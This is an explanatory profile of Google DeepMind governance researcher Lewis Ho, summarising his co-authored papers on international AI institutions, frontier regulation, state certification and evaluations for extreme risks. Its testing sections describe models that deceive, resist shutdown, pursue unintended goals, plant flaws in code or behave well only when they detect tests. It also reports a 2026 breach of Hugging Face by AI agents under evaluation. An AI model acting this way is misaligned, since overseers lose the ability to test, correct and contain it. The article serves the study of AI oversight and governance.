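# Lewis Ho: From Economics to AI Governance Research at Google DeepMind

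## Lewis Ho's education, role and collaborators

Lewis Ho is a researcher at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. He studies how companies, governments and international bodies should govern the most capable AI systems. Ho is the first author of a 2023 paper on international institutions for AI and a co-author of several papers on regulating and testing AI models. His name is also attached to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published protocols for detecting and managing severe risks from its models.

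Ho's field, AI governance, covers both the rules, standards and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, and the study of them. A researcher might ask who should check a new model before its release, or how two rival states could each confirm that the other is keeping to an agreement. Ho works on the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model of one year is an ordinary model a year or two later. The prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, underlies this work. Google DeepMind is openly trying to build AGI. In an August 2026 memo to staff, Demis Hassabis, who long led the laboratory, said that he had been working towards AGI his whole life and now felt it was near. Google published the memo in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*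 (2026).

A company with that aim has to decide which dangers to test a model for and what result would delay its release, even where no law applies. Outside researchers can advise on this, but they usually can't see unreleased models or internal test results. Companies also have a commercial reason to employ people in governance, because governments are writing AI laws and the companies want a say in them. Google DeepMind employs people for both purposes. According to MATS's *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*, Séb Krier works between research and strategy to shape the company's own policies on frontier AI. According to Ditchley's *Owen Larter*, Larter deals with governments and leads the company's work to shape regulation in the US, the UK, the EU and elsewhere. By title, Ho is on the research side, but the company still has a stake in what he finds.

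### From economics to Google DeepMind

Most of what is publicly known about Ho's education and career comes from a two-sentence biography, *Lewis Ho*, on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the biography, Ho was a PhD student in economics at Stanford University before he joined DeepMind, where he became a researcher on the AGI Strategy and Governance team. He studies the governance of frontier AI systems, "with an emphasis on institutional approaches".

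The phrase "PhD student" in Ho's biography could describe someone who finished the doctorate or someone who left to take a job. Nothing else in the biography shows which, so there isn't enough evidence to call him Dr Ho. The biography doesn't mention an undergraduate degree, the year he joined DeepMind, or a post at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation whose people co-wrote several of his papers. Economics is his only recorded training, and there is no sign of legal training or an earlier job in law or policy.

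Economics is a reasonable preparation for this work. Much of AI governance concerns incentives, such as why a company would slow down for safety when its competitors do not, or why a state would let inspectors in. Economists have long studied such problems. But the OECD gives neither Ho's field within economics nor a thesis topic, so any direct connection between his studies and his later papers is a guess.

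His arrival at DeepMind is hard to date. His entry in dblp, a widely used index of computer science publications, begins with a paper from May 2023 but lists no employer, so it does not establish that he was at the company by then. The entry is also a poor guide to his earlier work, because a computer science index would not normally include economics research.

Lewis Ho is easily confused with Daniel E. Ho, a professor of law, political science and computer science at Stanford who also works on AI and regulation. Both men have links to Stanford and to economics. Stanford Law School's page *Daniel Ho* lists Daniel as director of the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, a former member of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, and a senior fellow at Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

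### Dafoe, Barnhart, Trager and GovAI

Ho has repeatedly written with three political scientists. Allan Dafoe is the most senior of them at DeepMind, where he is Director of Frontier Safety and Governance. Before 2016, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he was a professor at Yale, where he studied peace between great powers, including the role of reputation and honour in starting wars. He also developed statistical methods for establishing cause and effect and taught them to doctoral students.

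Joslyn Barnhart taught political science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, before becoming a researcher at Google DeepMind. Robert Trager taught political science at the University of California, Los Angeles, before moving to Oxford, where he has helped direct the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He has also worked with GovAI on international governance. All three came to AI from the study of relations between states, which suits a research programme about international institutions better than a background in software would.

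GovAI connects several of these people. It began at the University of Oxford and later became an independent non-profit. Dafoe, who directs governance research at DeepMind, was GovAI's founding director and, according to the Oxford Martin School, sits on its board. DeepMind's governance researchers study the same questions as GovAI's staff, and the two groups write papers together. For example, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung of GovAI co-wrote a 2023 paper with Dafoe, Ho and others on testing models for extreme risks.

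GovAI's founder runs the relevant research at DeepMind, so when people from the company and the non-profit sign the same proposal, their agreement is weaker evidence than if two separate bodies had examined the question and reached the same answer. The arguments in the joint papers may still be good, but the range of institutions on the title page adds little to their credibility.

### Counting the co-authors

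Ho's dblp entry, last updated on 29 May 2024, listed six papers, all preprints. Researchers post preprints online without waiting for peer review. Three of the papers are about testing AI models, one is about regulation, and two are about international arrangements.

| Subject of the paper | Year | Number of authors | Ho's place | Dafoe, Barnhart or Trager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for extreme risks | 2023 | 21 | 11th | Dafoe |
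| Regulation of frontier AI | 2023 | 24 | 16th | Barnhart, Trager |
| International institutions | 2023 | 11 | 1st | Dafoe, Barnhart, Trager |
| Certification of states' AI rules | 2023 | 12 | 6th | Trager |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 2024 | 27 | 16th | Dafoe |
| Broader safety testing | 2024 | 19 | 16th | Dafoe, Barnhart |

Dafoe is on four of the six papers, Barnhart and Trager are on three each, and every paper has at least one of them. Some overlap is likely with author lists this long, but 67 of Ho's 85 co-authors appear only once. Sebastian Farquhar is the only other person on three papers, all of which are about testing.

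Ho's co-authors also differ by subject. Dafoe is on all three testing papers, and Trager is on all three papers about regulation and international arrangements but none of the testing papers. Barnhart, like Ho, has worked on both kinds. Dafoe, Barnhart and Trager appear together only on the international institutions paper, which is also the only one Ho led. The count covers only six papers over about a year and stops in May 2024, so it describes one period of his career and may not describe the present.

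### What a byline shows

The author lists show clearly how much Ho contributed to one of these papers, but give only a vague idea for the other five.

In computer science, the first author has usually done the most work, and the last author is often the senior person who supervised it. Economists commonly list everyone alphabetically. Ho's papers mix the two customs. On the regulation paper, the last 18 of the 24 names are in alphabetical order, from Avin to Wolf. Ho is 16th because his name begins with H, so his position doesn't show what he did. The same is true of his sixth place on the certification paper, where the alphabetical order starts with the fourth name.

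The institutions paper also lists authors alphabetically from Bengio to Snidal, but Ho, Barnhart and Trager come before them, out of alphabetical order. Someone chose to put those three first, and Ho's place at the head of the list is good evidence that he led the paper.

The names on the testing papers are not in alphabetical order, so the order probably reflects contribution or seniority. Dafoe is last or second to last on each, where senior authors usually appear. Ho is in the middle or towards the end, which would fit a supporting role, perhaps advising on how test results should feed into decisions about a model. But this is speculation, because author lists don't show who ran experiments, drafted sections or commented on drafts.

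It reveals even less about opinions. Someone can sign a paper with 23 other people while disagreeing with a paragraph of it or having no firm view on half the recommendations. The positions in these papers belong to the groups that wrote them. Ho had a share in them, but its size is unknown except on the institutions paper.

### His present role and the 2026 reorganisation

The OECD's undated biography of Ho gives his title as "AGI Strategy and Governance Researcher" and his employer as Google DeepMind. Google introduced that name in April 2023, when it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, so the biography cannot be older than that, but it could be more than three years old. His title and team in late 2026 are unconfirmed.

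The team's place in the company is also not entirely clear. The phrase "Frontier Safety and Governance" appears in Dafoe's title and in the team name given in INSA's *Lucy Lim*, a profile of a DeepMind research scientist. This may be Ho's team under a newer name, a larger unit that contains it, or a separate, related team. At some point the frontier safety and governance teams came under Tom Lue, a lawyer and former general counsel of DeepMind. Stanford's *Tom Lue* describes him as the laboratory's vice president of Frontier AI Global Affairs, who is also responsible for its legal and public policy staff.

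Google reorganised the laboratory in the summer of 2026. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would hand over daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, and become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Their memos do not mention the governance or responsibility teams. Later that month, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had reviewed an internal email, reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, roughly 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. This account of her report comes from a 27 August summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The trade publication DIGITIMES dated the move to early September in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind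 overhaul* (2026).

The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building, Shopifreaks reported. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to shape safety across its models and products. Both sides could be right, because a team can gain influence across a company and still see less of how one model is developed. For a team that tests models before release, that loss seems more serious than the gain.

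None of this shows that Ho's team was part of the move. The newsletter mentions neither Ho nor the AGI Strategy and Governance team, and the work it describes, hazard testing and the psychology of chatbot use, is not the institutional research that the OECD attributes to him. This suggests, but only weakly, that his team stayed where it was, since Ho has co-written papers on model testing and a unit of 90 people can do several kinds of work. Lue's title includes the words "Global Affairs", but it doesn't help settle the question, because Stanford lists it as a post at Google DeepMind, whereas the 90 people were leaving DeepMind for a Google-wide organisation. If Ho's team did go with them, research on how governments should regulate AI would now come from the same part of Google that lobbies those governments.

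## The 2023 proposal for four international AI institutions

In 2023, people calling for international control of AI usually modelled their proposals on existing institutions. Some wanted an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and others wanted an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In July of that year, Ho and ten co-authors published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They started with the problems, asking which benefits and risks of AI need international action, what jobs that action involves, and what kind of organisation could do each job. They sketched four organisations, but said they weren't arguing that these were the most promising ones.

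The authors discussed early work at a seminar in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November made such questions popular. Only three of them worked at DeepMind, although a summary on the OECD's AI policy website credits the paper to the company. Most of the other authors were academics, and two had ties to OpenAI.

### Why national rules may not be enough

A company in one country can release a model that someone in another uses to attack a third. Ho and colleagues pointed to AI tools that had already reinvented dangerous chemicals, and to models that could write malicious code or search software for weaknesses. Accidents could also spread across borders as companies use AI in riskier settings. A country with strict rules would still be exposed to models built elsewhere, so its regulation might fail even at home.

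The benefits also cross borders, but unevenly. Many countries lack the computing power, internet access or trained people to use AI, and developers may not design for their needs. Conflicting national rules could make this worse, because a developer might refuse to export to a country where it fears misuse or theft of its technology.

Competition between countries also discourages regulation. A government that restrains its own AI companies bears the disadvantages alone, while other countries, including its rivals, share the gain in safety. Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and expected this pressure to grow as AI improved.

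Competition is the strongest of these arguments for an international institution. If harm crossing borders were the only problem, states could copy each other's good laws. Competition makes this unreliable because each state gains by being the one that doesn't adopt them. The same incentive also makes an institution hard to create, since the states that gain most from racing would have to agree to stop.

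### Eight functions in two groups

The authors derived eight functions from these problems. The first four concern research and the spread of technology, and the other four rules and their enforcement.

| Group | Function | What it involves | International efforts in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and diffusion | Support safety research | Studying how models fail or become dangerous, and how to prevent it | British and US proposals at an early stage |
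| Research and diffusion | Build consensus | Reaching a shared view of opportunities and risks | OECD, G7, the UN's telecoms agency and others |
| Research and diffusion | Develop frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | Possibly the same early proposals |
| Research and diffusion | Widen access | Providing systems, training and infrastructure | None listed |
| Rules and enforcement | Set standards | Writing guidelines for developing, using and regulating AI | International standards bodies |
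| Rules and enforcement | Support implementation | Helping countries put the standards into practice | Little |
| Rules and enforcement | Monitor compliance | Auditing, evaluating, certifying or licensing | Little |
| Rules and enforcement | Control inputs | Tracking or restricting chips, data and models | US, Japanese and Dutch chip export controls |

Ho and colleagues also rated how far each function would serve four aims: spreading benefits, harmonising regulation, making AI development safe, and managing rivalry between states. They gave the intrusive functions, monitoring and input controls, a firm "yes" only for managing rivalry. For safety, they gave those two functions and safety research a "maybe". Building consensus, setting standards and helping countries apply them got a "yes" for safety.

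### A scientific panel like the one on climate

The first of the four models, a Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to establish what is known about advanced AI and give governments a common starting point. Its main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Similar bodies cover biodiversity and the ozone layer.

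According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote the IPCC's most recent assessment at the time, drawing on 14,000 scientific papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison, so a commission would have to stimulate research as well as summarise it, for example by holding conferences and publishing research agendas.

The authors also worried that broad membership, though it would make a commission more legitimate, could make agreement harder, and that AI has no established discipline like climate science to help a commission resist political pressure. They recommended a clear buffer between experts and policymakers, and suggested adopting the IPCC's aim of being relevant to policy without prescribing it. They concluded that a commission is worth attempting in most circumstances but might fail to build consensus, and that a less formal advisory panel might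 keep up with AI better.

A body much like this now exists. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel was politically contested before its first meeting. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The delegate from the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated.

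The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, covering seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights. In September it issued a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on that summer's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents.

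The UN's AI panel works faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Its author, Tony Oweke, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, but they have no such role in the AI panel. This makes the AI panel more independent but may leave governments less committed to its findings. The panel's short briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the technology industry's influence, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. He also calls the resolution that created the panel vague. The 2023 paper anticipated the choice between speed and authority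 but did not propose a way to have both.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train it, and that this makes a report meant to be neutral political. A buffer between experts and governments wouldn't solve this problem, because the experts themselves wrote the wording he objects to.

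Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, co-wrote the 2023 paper, but there is no evidence that the paper led to the panel. Others had proposed an IPCC for AI well before, and Ho and colleagues cite one proposal from 2018. The panel's mandate to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" resembles their advice, but the IPCC used that formula first.

### Setting standards and checking compliance

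The second model, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would write safety standards, help governments adopt them and possibly check that they had done so. Ho and colleagues compared it to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

Checking compliance is the hardest of these jobs, and the methods vary widely. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. A developer might register its large training runs, or a government might report on how it was applying the standards. Self-reporting is relatively easy to accept because the reporter controls what it discloses, but for the same reason it offers little protection against cheating.

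FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization go further by examining whether a country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. Applied to AI, this approach would require governments to accept outside judgement of their laws and regulators, but inspectors would not need access to AI companies.

At the far end, an international body would detect and inspect large data centres, partly as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. Ho and colleagues expected some states to resist such an agreement because others might cheat in secret and because inspections might reveal their own commercial and military secrets to adversaries. A state with both fears would want tough inspections of its rivals but refuse the same inspections at home. Ho and colleagues also noted that negotiating verification was difficult for the Chemical Weapons Convention and unsuccessful for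 the Biological Weapons Convention.

Their partial answer relies on hardware. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, which makes large projects easier to track, and automated monitoring might check a training run without exposing its secrets. But Ho and colleagues also cite estimates that weaken this answer, in which the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $1 million in 2027. Inspectors of large data centres might still catch the newest models but miss many groups able to reproduce older ones, including any dangerous ones. Ho and colleagues recognise this longer-term problem and suggest that states might then consider controlling the inputs to AI.

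The organisation would face problems even if it carried out no inspections. International standards take years to write, while a frontier model can be outdated within a year. Billions of people use AI, so someone has to decide which systems are dangerous enough to cover. States also need a reason to join. The paper's suggestions include technical help, access to computing power and, more forcefully, restrictions on AI imports from uncertified countries. A small club of leading states could move faster, but it might struggle to get other states to join later.

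As of 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI data centres. The most prominent recent plan for standards came from Ho's own laboratory. In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign ones, would have to pass them before entering the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis hoped the plan would be a starting point for shared international standards.

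This fits a suggestion in the 2023 paper that a few leading AI states could act first on urgent risks. It would also give foreign developers a strong reason to comply, since few would want to lose American customers. But other countries would be subject to standards they had no part in writing. Hassabis doesn't mention the paper, and there is no evidence that Ho contributed to his plan.

The plan soon changed. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body to answer to the US government and to be running by the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, as Digital Journal's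 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. But the three companies now planned to launch without government oversight in late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

李 relays more of that reporting in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A White House plan for a joint public-private regulator reportedly stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The companies' own body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Some people in the industry feared that it would shut out competitors, especially developers of open models. The proposed body differs greatly from the 2023 model, in which an organisation would set international standards and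 help states adopt them.

### Sharing the technology

Ho and colleagues described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that might buy access to existing models, or pay for systems that work in neglected languages, and then offer them at a fair price. It would work similarly to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries.

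It could also have a more ambitious purpose, which the authors called speculative. States might receive access to its technology in return for accepting limits, such as stricter regulation or restraint in military AI. A neutral group of countries that had its own powerful AI might also make an AI race less dangerous, because falling behind would matter less. Their examples for this role were the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose normal supply fails, and a proposal made after the Second World War for an international authority over atomic energy.

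These are the weakest analogies in the paper. Unlike a vaccine, which works once a nurse has given it, an AI model is of little use without electricity, internet access and people who know what to do with it. A highly capable model can also do harm, for example if someone turns it into a cyberweapon, and a stolen one can be copied indefinitely, while reactor fuel gets used up. The authors recognized that poorer countries face much more fundamental obstacles than lack of access, and they doubted that the Collaborative would be a better use of development money than the alternatives. To limit the spread of dangerous systems, they proposed strict security and, if necessary, the exclusion of states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. They left open whether the Collaborative could share AI generously and still be safe.

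The closest equivalent in 2026 is probably the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Its founding agreement calls for beneficial, safe and fair AI, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The organisation is outside the UN, and its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). At the opening, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years.

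Training is a sensible response to the paper's first doubt, although 5,000 places will meet little of the need. Xinhua's report mentions no plan to build or distribute a shared frontier model. This also isn't the neutral coalition Ho and colleagues had in mind, because China set it up and is one of the main competitors in AI.

### Pooling safety research

The last proposed institution, the AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers the computing power, engineers and access to AI models to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Safety research benefits people who don't pay for it, so it may be underfunded, and a joint project could spread the cost. The precedents are CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment.

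The collaboration at CERN owns its accelerator, but the most advanced AI models belong to companies, which have good reasons to limit outsiders' access. A researcher with deep access might copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and his colleagues suggested matching access to the task. People designing tests can often work through the kind of remote connection customers use. Those studying a model's internal workings need the model itself, but an older one may be enough.

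The authors also feared that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how models are made and influence the people making them. Joint appointments might help. Merging the project with the Commission on Frontier AI might also help, though it would not ease the staffing problem.

As of 2026, there is a network of national institutes that test AI. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made the UK coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

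AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in time for a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The guidance covers topics such as how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. This is useful and makes the members' work easier to compare, but sharing methods is closer to writing voluntary standards than to running an institution like CERN. China, which has some of the strongest AI developers outside the US, isn't a member of the network.

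### What Ho wrote alone

Ho alone signed two short pieces about the paper. Both mostly summarise it, so they add only a little to what is known of his own views.

The first, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), appeared on DeepMind's website on 11 July 2023. In it, Ho called analogies a useful start but warned that AI "will be unlike aviation, particle physics, or nuclear technology". This is his clearest statement of why the group began with functions. He also wrote that standard-setting is slow partly because governments have few people who understand frontier AI, a point the paper does not stress. Even this post may not be a purely personal view, since it is on the company's website and uses the phrase "our latest paper".

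The second, for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, followed on 22 August under the same title as the paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. At the end, Ho (2023) listed what he thought could deserve more attention. He did not say which of the four institutions he would build first, but suggested that researchers could work out which models best suit present needs, given existing AI policy efforts. They could also study how to design such institutions in practice and whether their problems can be solved, and start laying the practical groundwork for any that prove necessary.

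## Joint papers on regulation, certification and model testing

The institutions paper left open how to find out whether a model is dangerous and how a government would make a company act on the finding. Ho co-wrote three other papers in 2023 that address these questions. He was 11th of 21 authors on a May paper about testing models, 16th of 24 on a July paper about national regulation, and sixth of 12 on an August paper about certifying states.

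According to a notice in the regulation paper, its authors need not agree with every claim, and their contributions ranged from writing to attending a workshop on a draft. The notice credits six people, not including Ho, with a significant contribution. Trager, Kreps and Harack summarised the certification paper for GovAI, without Ho, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

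### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wanted developers to test for harm on a scale that ordinary tests of bias or accuracy do not cover, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or war between states. They proposed dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. They also proposed alignment evaluations, which measure whether the model tends to behave harmfully, for instance by pursuing goals that nobody gave it, resisting shutdown or giving in to a malicious user.

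A model can have either the ability or the tendency without the other. One that could design a weapon might refuse every request to do so. It would be safe with most users, but someone who stole it could retrain it to comply. Another model might often try to deceive people, but so clumsily that nobody believes it. It would do little harm, though its developer would be unwise to train a more capable version in the same way.

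Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it misbehaved. Developers would then release it only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities a model might have: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. Some are fairly easy to turn into a test. In Make-me-say, a game DeepMind was using, a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

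Tendencies are harder to test. A few successes at Make-me-say show that a model can manipulate people, but no number of polite conversations can show that it never will. A model may state that it does not object to being shut down and still try to prevent a shutdown when it has a real chance. The authors suggested using AI to write a wide range of test situations, setting traps that seem to offer a chance to misbehave, and examining a model's internal workings. They recognised that a model could behave well only during tests if it can detect them.

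Capability tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting models to reason step by step could greatly improve their performance, so earlier tests would have underestimated it.

### Acting on the results

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to affect decisions from the start of a model's development. Before a large training run, a developer would test earlier and smaller models to try to predict what the new one could do. It would then test the new model regularly during training. A worrying result should delay or pause the run while the developer looks for the cause, changes the training method or settles for a weaker model. They also advised against promising customers or investors a firm release date.

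Developers would release a model in stages, giving more people access as evidence of its safety accumulated. They would keep testing it after release, because users discover new abilities and updates change the model. Internal use might also require testing, since a model that helps write its developer's code could plant flaws in it.

The more dangerous a model appeared, the more security it would need against outsiders, employees and the model itself. A developer might limit the model's network access, separate it from other systems, require two people to approve any change, and prepare a way to disable it quickly.

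The paper's procedure is sensible, but it doesn't specify which result should stop a training run. A company could follow it fully and still set its limits too high. Google DeepMind later tried to define such limits in its Frontier Safety Framework.

Testing also carries risks. A developer that trains a model until it passes a test may only teach it to pass that test, so the authors recommended keeping some tests secret. They compared deliberate cheating of this kind to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. They also warned that a badly managed test of whether a model could spread might let it spread. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 showed that a test can harm outsiders.

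### The case for regulating frontier AI

A company that runs its own tests also judges its own results. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that this wouldn't protect the public well enough, and that governments would have to step in. They described three problems that rules for particular industries, such as medicine or policing, would not solve:

- Unexpected capabilities: a model may gain a dangerous ability that its developer neither intended nor noticed, and users may add more by connecting it to new tools.
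- Deployment safety: developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards.
- Proliferation: models spread quickly. In 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMa model, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

These problems are worse together. If a developer misses a dangerous ability and the model then leaks, the developer cannot recall the model when someone later discovers the ability. This is the paper's best argument for rules that apply before release, and in some cases before training.

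The paper proposed three building blocks for regulation. Companies, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, perhaps with government coordination. Regulators would use registration, reporting, audits and whistleblower protection to learn what developers were doing. Governments would need ways to get companies to follow the standards, from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

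Licensing was the most controversial of these. A licensing authority can refuse permission in advance, while a regulator with the power to fine can act only after a company breaks the rules. Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring licences to release a model, as with new medicines, and to develop one, since someone could steal a model before its release. They thought licensing would be excessive for the AI of 2023 and justified only if models came to pose a large enough risk to public safety.

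Under their first safety standards, developers would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably they could control it, let outside experts examine it, follow set rules for release, and keep checking it afterwards, perhaps every three months. The release rules would depend on the risk. A chatbot that answers school biology questions might need no special restrictions. A model that could help make vaccines but also predict dangerous pathogens might need identity checks on users and limits on retraining. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, its developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

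### Objections and replies

Anderljung and colleagues listed the main objections to their plan. The most awkward for them is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Much of the expertise regulators need is inside a few AI companies. They recommended consulting academics and civil society, using independent experts, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. These measures would probably help, but regulators would still depend on the companies for expertise. Two of the paper's six main contributors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, and both companies would have needed licences under the plan.

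Regulation could also favour large companies, which can afford more lawyers and testers than start-ups. The authors suggested subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuse of market power, and a clear exemption for models trained with less than a set amount of computing. Their example was 10²⁶ operations, which they estimated would cost about $100 million or more. The exemption is their best answer because it would spare universities and most start-ups. But training keeps getting more efficient, so a fixed limit would eventually exempt dangerous models, while lowering it would bring smaller developers under the rules.

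Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have a stronger complaint. The paper says companies should be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, but nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied. It acknowledges that open models make AI cheaper and help outside researchers hold companies to account. It compares delaying the release of the riskiest models to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until its maker can fix it. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because a dangerous ability, unlike most software flaws, may have no fix, and the delay could then amount to a ban on publishing some models.

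If companies moved abroad to avoid the rules, governments could still regulate the models available in their own countries. The authors called for checks and balances to prevent governments from abusing their power to block models, but left the design of those safeguards to others.

### How an international body would certify states

To extend such rules across borders, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies that a state's rules and enforcement meet a standard. It would not certify each company. This develops the standards organisation from the institutions paper. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

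1. A group of states creates an International AI Organization, which writes minimum safety standards with national regulators.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. If both are good enough, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states ban imports of products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified state.
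5. They may also stop selling AI chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

In a stricter version, a state would have to adopt the trade bans to gain certification. This addresses a common weakness of international agreements, which is that punishing a rule-breaker is costly, so each state would rather leave it to the others. With the bans already in national law, punishment would follow automatically unless governments acted to stop it.

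The certification paper sketched standards that would require licences for large models, the companies that train them and the data centres those companies use. Its example threshold for models was 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure in the regulation paper a month earlier. Ho and Trager co-wrote both papers. Both figures were illustrative, but the gap between them shows how unsettled the scope of regulation was.

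Aviation is the main precedent. ICAO, the UN's aviation body, audits states, and the US can ban a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short. Trager and colleagues noted that worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO began, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over that period, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

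### A state that loses certification

Suppose a mid-sized certified country has one frontier AI company and a large car industry. Its law requires a licence for large training runs, but its regulator is short of staff and fears driving the company abroad. The company trains a model without a licence, and the regulator does nothing. At the country's next review, the International AI Organization finds that the country does not enforce the law and withdraws its certification.

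Other members then block the company's model. They also block the country's cars if the makers used the model, and chip-producing members stop sending the company new chips. The car makers did nothing wrong, but they have a strong reason to press their government for a better regulator. The government could hire more inspectors, or ask the international organisation to monitor the company on its behalf. Once the organisation is satisfied, it restores certification and trade resumes.

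The scheme works in this example because the country needs foreign customers and foreign chips. It would work much less well against the United States, which has a huge home market and many of the leading AI companies. If the US lost certification, other members would have to give up much of the AI they use, and many would probably suspend the ban instead. Trager and colleagues recognised that the departure of a key state could weaken or destroy the stricter agreement. The US has since objected even to a UN scientific panel on AI, so it seems unlikely to let an international body judge its laws.

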